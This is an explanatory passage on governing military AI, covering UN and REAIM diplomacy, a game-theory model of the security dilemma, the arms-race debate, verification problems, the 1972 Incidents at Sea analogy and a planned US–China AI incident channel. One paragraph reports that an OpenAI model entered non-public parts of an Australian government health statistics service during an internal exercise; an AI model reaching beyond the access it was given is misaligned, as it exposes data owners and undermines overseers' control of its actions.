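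The United States neither opposed the military AI text nor abstained in 2024, but it voted against the follow-up text a year later. The follow-up only arranged more discussion, so the vote seems to reflect a changed attitude towards the UN's role more than a dispute about any rule.

Outside the UN, governments, companies and researchers meet at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, where more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a modest call to action. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, Reuters reported, and the United States and China declined. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

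None of these documents binds its signatories, though they may still change what armies do. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarises five regional consultations that government officials attended before the Spanish summit, in places such as Islamabad and Nairobi. States reported new national strategies and better procedures for buying and reviewing military AI. In one exercise, participants chose which assurances to demand before buying a surveillance swarm, a decision-support system or AI for electronic warfare. Many governments nonetheless preferred to hold talks between states at the UN. Afina credits the consultations with encouraging progress, but governments described their own achievements, and some might have written the same strategies without the consultations.

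The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague. Governments that endorse it commit to testing systems throughout their life, training personnel to recognise automation bias, and keeping the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These are sensible measures, and several would address problems in the Patriot and Maven cases. By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. Nobody checks whether endorsers comply. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States removed that passage before other states joined in November 2023.

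In summer 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, opened a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, the UN's first permanent platform on these subjects. The centre's new forum is meant to bring together governments, companies and researchers. ETV Bharat reported that UNIDIR was also consulting software developers, subcontractors and investors about voluntary guidelines for industry. It makes sense to include subcontractors because a part they build may fail. UNIDIR can give advice and host meetings, but it cannot regulate companies or armies.

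### The security dilemma and the arms-race debate

The security dilemma may lead states to build weapons that none of them wants. When one state tries to protect itself, another feels less safe and responds, and both may end up worse off. For example, a country might install AI that lets its air defences react within seconds. Its neighbour can't tell whether the system is only for defence or also meant to shield an attack by that country, so the neighbour speeds up its own missiles. Each side now has less time to decide in a crisis, even if neither planned to attack.

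A simple game shows when reassurance can help. In the game, each state can either test a new system thoroughly or rush it into service. The invented numbers below show how much one state values each outcome.

| The state's choice | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 4 | 1 |
| Rush | 3 | 2 |

The state prefers to test if its rival does, but it fears being the only one to test. If it thinks the chance that its rival will test is p, testing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so testing is better only when p is above 50%. An exchange of information that raises p from 40% to 60% would reassure the state enough to test, even though it changes nothing about the weapons. But if the state wanted an advantage so much that being the only one to rush were worth 5 instead of 3, it would rush whatever it expected its rival to do, and reassurance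 alone would not change its decision.

Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the competition in military AI, though often called an arms race, does not meet the usual definition of one. An arms race is usually defined as two or more rivals increasing their military spending or forces abnormally fast in response to one another. Scharre found that AI accounted for less than 1% of American defence spending and was a general-purpose technology that civilian companies were developing for their own reasons. He still thought the competition dangerous, because governments that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing, and combat may become too fast for people to control.

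Scharre was right about the definition of an arms race, but spending is a poor measure of software that armies can copy cheaply. The ceiling of Maven's contract is about $260 million a year, or roughly 0.03% of a Pentagon budget of more than $800 billion. That figure is too small to indicate an arms race, yet the number of Maven users doubled in eight months of 2026. Drone production is closer to a traditional arms race because factories have to build each drone. Ukraine and Russia have expanded production enormously, but they are at war, and "arms race" usually describes competition in peacetime.

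Wars can also speed up competition among states that are not fighting. Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller conflicts serve as testing grounds, and describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. Seeing a rival's AI work in battle gives a government better evidence of a threat than a laboratory demonstration could. Whether this makes war between great powers more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence, which Kempkey and colleagues leave open.

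### Why limits on AI are hard to check

Arms control has usually relied on objects that inspectors can see and count. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped deployed warheads at 1,550 on each side until it expired in February 2026. A similar cap on copies of a targeting program would be almost useless because software is so scalable. An army could make thousands more copies after the inspectors left and delete them before the next visit. A treaty could instead count the drones that run the software, but this would miss programs like Lavender, which need no special weapon.

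Because military AI can be repurposed, permitted and prohibited systems are hard to tell apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a similar problem with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Drones that wait for a pilot to choose a target and drones that choose their own may differ only in software, so inspectors have nothing similar to measure.

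Because AI is widely distributed, many more parties need watching. If each party to an agreement has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is about 90% with two parties but only 36% with twenty. Armed groups and private companies do not sign treaties between states, so governments would have to control them through national law.

The parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention have never agreed on a formal system of verification, partly because so many governments and companies do biological research and most of it has peaceful uses. The convention still makes biological weapons illegal and helps to stigmatise them, so an AI treaty without inspections could have some value too. But the Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, and a government would fear similar cheating by its rivals under an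 unverified AI treaty.

### What worked at sea

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union avoided most of these problems because it regulated behaviour instead of counting weapons. In the 1960s the two navies harassed each other at close range, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement required each side's ships to stay clear of the other's formations, announce manoeuvres with recognised signals, and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side. Aircraft also had to avoid mock attacks on ships.

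Neither side needed inspectors, because a captain whose ship was nearly hit could see the violation. Officers from both navies met every year to review the incidents, usually without publicity. The agreement placed no limit on the size of either fleet, so neither government had to give up military power to join it. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents had become much less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s probably contributed to the decline, but the meetings continued when relations deteriorated. The agreement did not prevent every clash. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

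Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international agreement of this kind for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). The agreement might set a minimum distance between crewless boats and warships, require a visible signal when a vessel is operating without a human controller, and name an officer to contact if the vessel behaves strangely. Its rules would have to be more precise than those of 1972, because a captain knows what "remain well clear" means in a crowded strait, but a programmer needs a distance in metres and instructions for when the strait is too narrow.

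No states have adopted such an agreement, but the United States and China already have a forum where they could discuss one. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the two militaries met on 18–20 November to review their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. They could add crewless vessels to those rules without creating a new institution. This approach suits drones at sea or in the air, because the other side can observe their movements, but it is much less useful for software inside a headquarters, where foreign crews cannot see what it does.

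### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The most prominent new one began on 20 September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* notes he did not explain how it would work. Within a week, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to create a channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) confirms this with statements from both governments.

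An incident in Australia shows why such a channel could be useful. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. If the model had entered a Chinese defence network instead, Beijing might reasonably have suspected an American cyberattack. A quick message could have explained what had happened and told officials how to stop it.

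China would also have to believe the message. A government that had launched a deliberate attack might call it an accident, so the message would need supporting evidence, such as the model's logs. AI makes an accident harder to prove because even the model's developers may be unable to explain a failure or promise that it won't recur. Reporting an incident also exposes a weakness, which gives both governments a reason to stay silent.

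As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, had noted in September that the threshold for reporting was unclear. A serious warning could get lost among routine software faults if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, the two sides may not use the channel until a crisis, when they have the least time to learn how. The channel also depends on each side answering the other's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

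In an AI safety channel between the United States and China, each government could report only the incidents it knows about. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Some states have such laws, but Congress has not passed the federal proposals. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides supervision among several agencies. A reporting law in each country would therefore probably improve the channel more than better communications equipment would.

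### Exchanges on testing and human involvement

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary of the planned talks did not mention this. Such exchanges could benefit both sides, because each would be safer if the other's systems failed less often. American officials set a precedent in the 1960s by sharing information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

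Militaries can share testing methods more easily than test results. Two militaries could compare how they test a model for escalation, such as how many times they repeat each crisis question, without revealing which questions their own models got wrong. Even so, better testing can help a rival build better weapons. The United States has also given AI testing little money. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of its main federal AI testing agency at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's.

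After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

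Like the nuclear statement, the wording would rule out very little. The campaign against Iran would have complied with it, because people approved the targets. To affect cases like Maven and Lavender, the two governments would have to say which decisions a human must make and what that person must check.

### Verification as a research problem

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that diplomats cannot solve these problems alone, because they lack methods for defining and measuring dangerous capabilities. There is a precedent for scientists taking part in the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. AI researchers could similarly work out which parts of a system, such as its code, training data or logs, states can open to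 inspectors without revealing military secrets.

One proposal is to monitor the computing power that armies use to develop AI. Chips and electricity are physical, so inspectors can measure them. The paper suggests that computing power may be more closely related to risk in military systems than in AI generally, but presents this as a hypothesis for researchers to test. The drones in Ukraine give some reason to doubt it, because they run on cheap modules and their makers can train a recognition model with far less computing power than a leading chatbot needs. Limits on computing power would be more useful for controlling the development of very large models.

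Critics object that transparency can cause instability if inspectors discover a weakness their government can exploit. Researchers could reduce this risk with methods that confirm one fact and reveal little else. A cryptographic hash, for instance, turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different fingerprint. A state could register the fingerprint of a drone program that requires a pilot to choose each target. Inspectors could later check that a drone still carried the same program without reading it.

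Experts whom both sides trusted would first have to examine the registered program in a secure room to confirm that it waits for a pilot, because the fingerprint alone would not prove this. Inspectors would also need to read the drone's memory by a method its owner could not fake, and to make sure that the memory held no second program.
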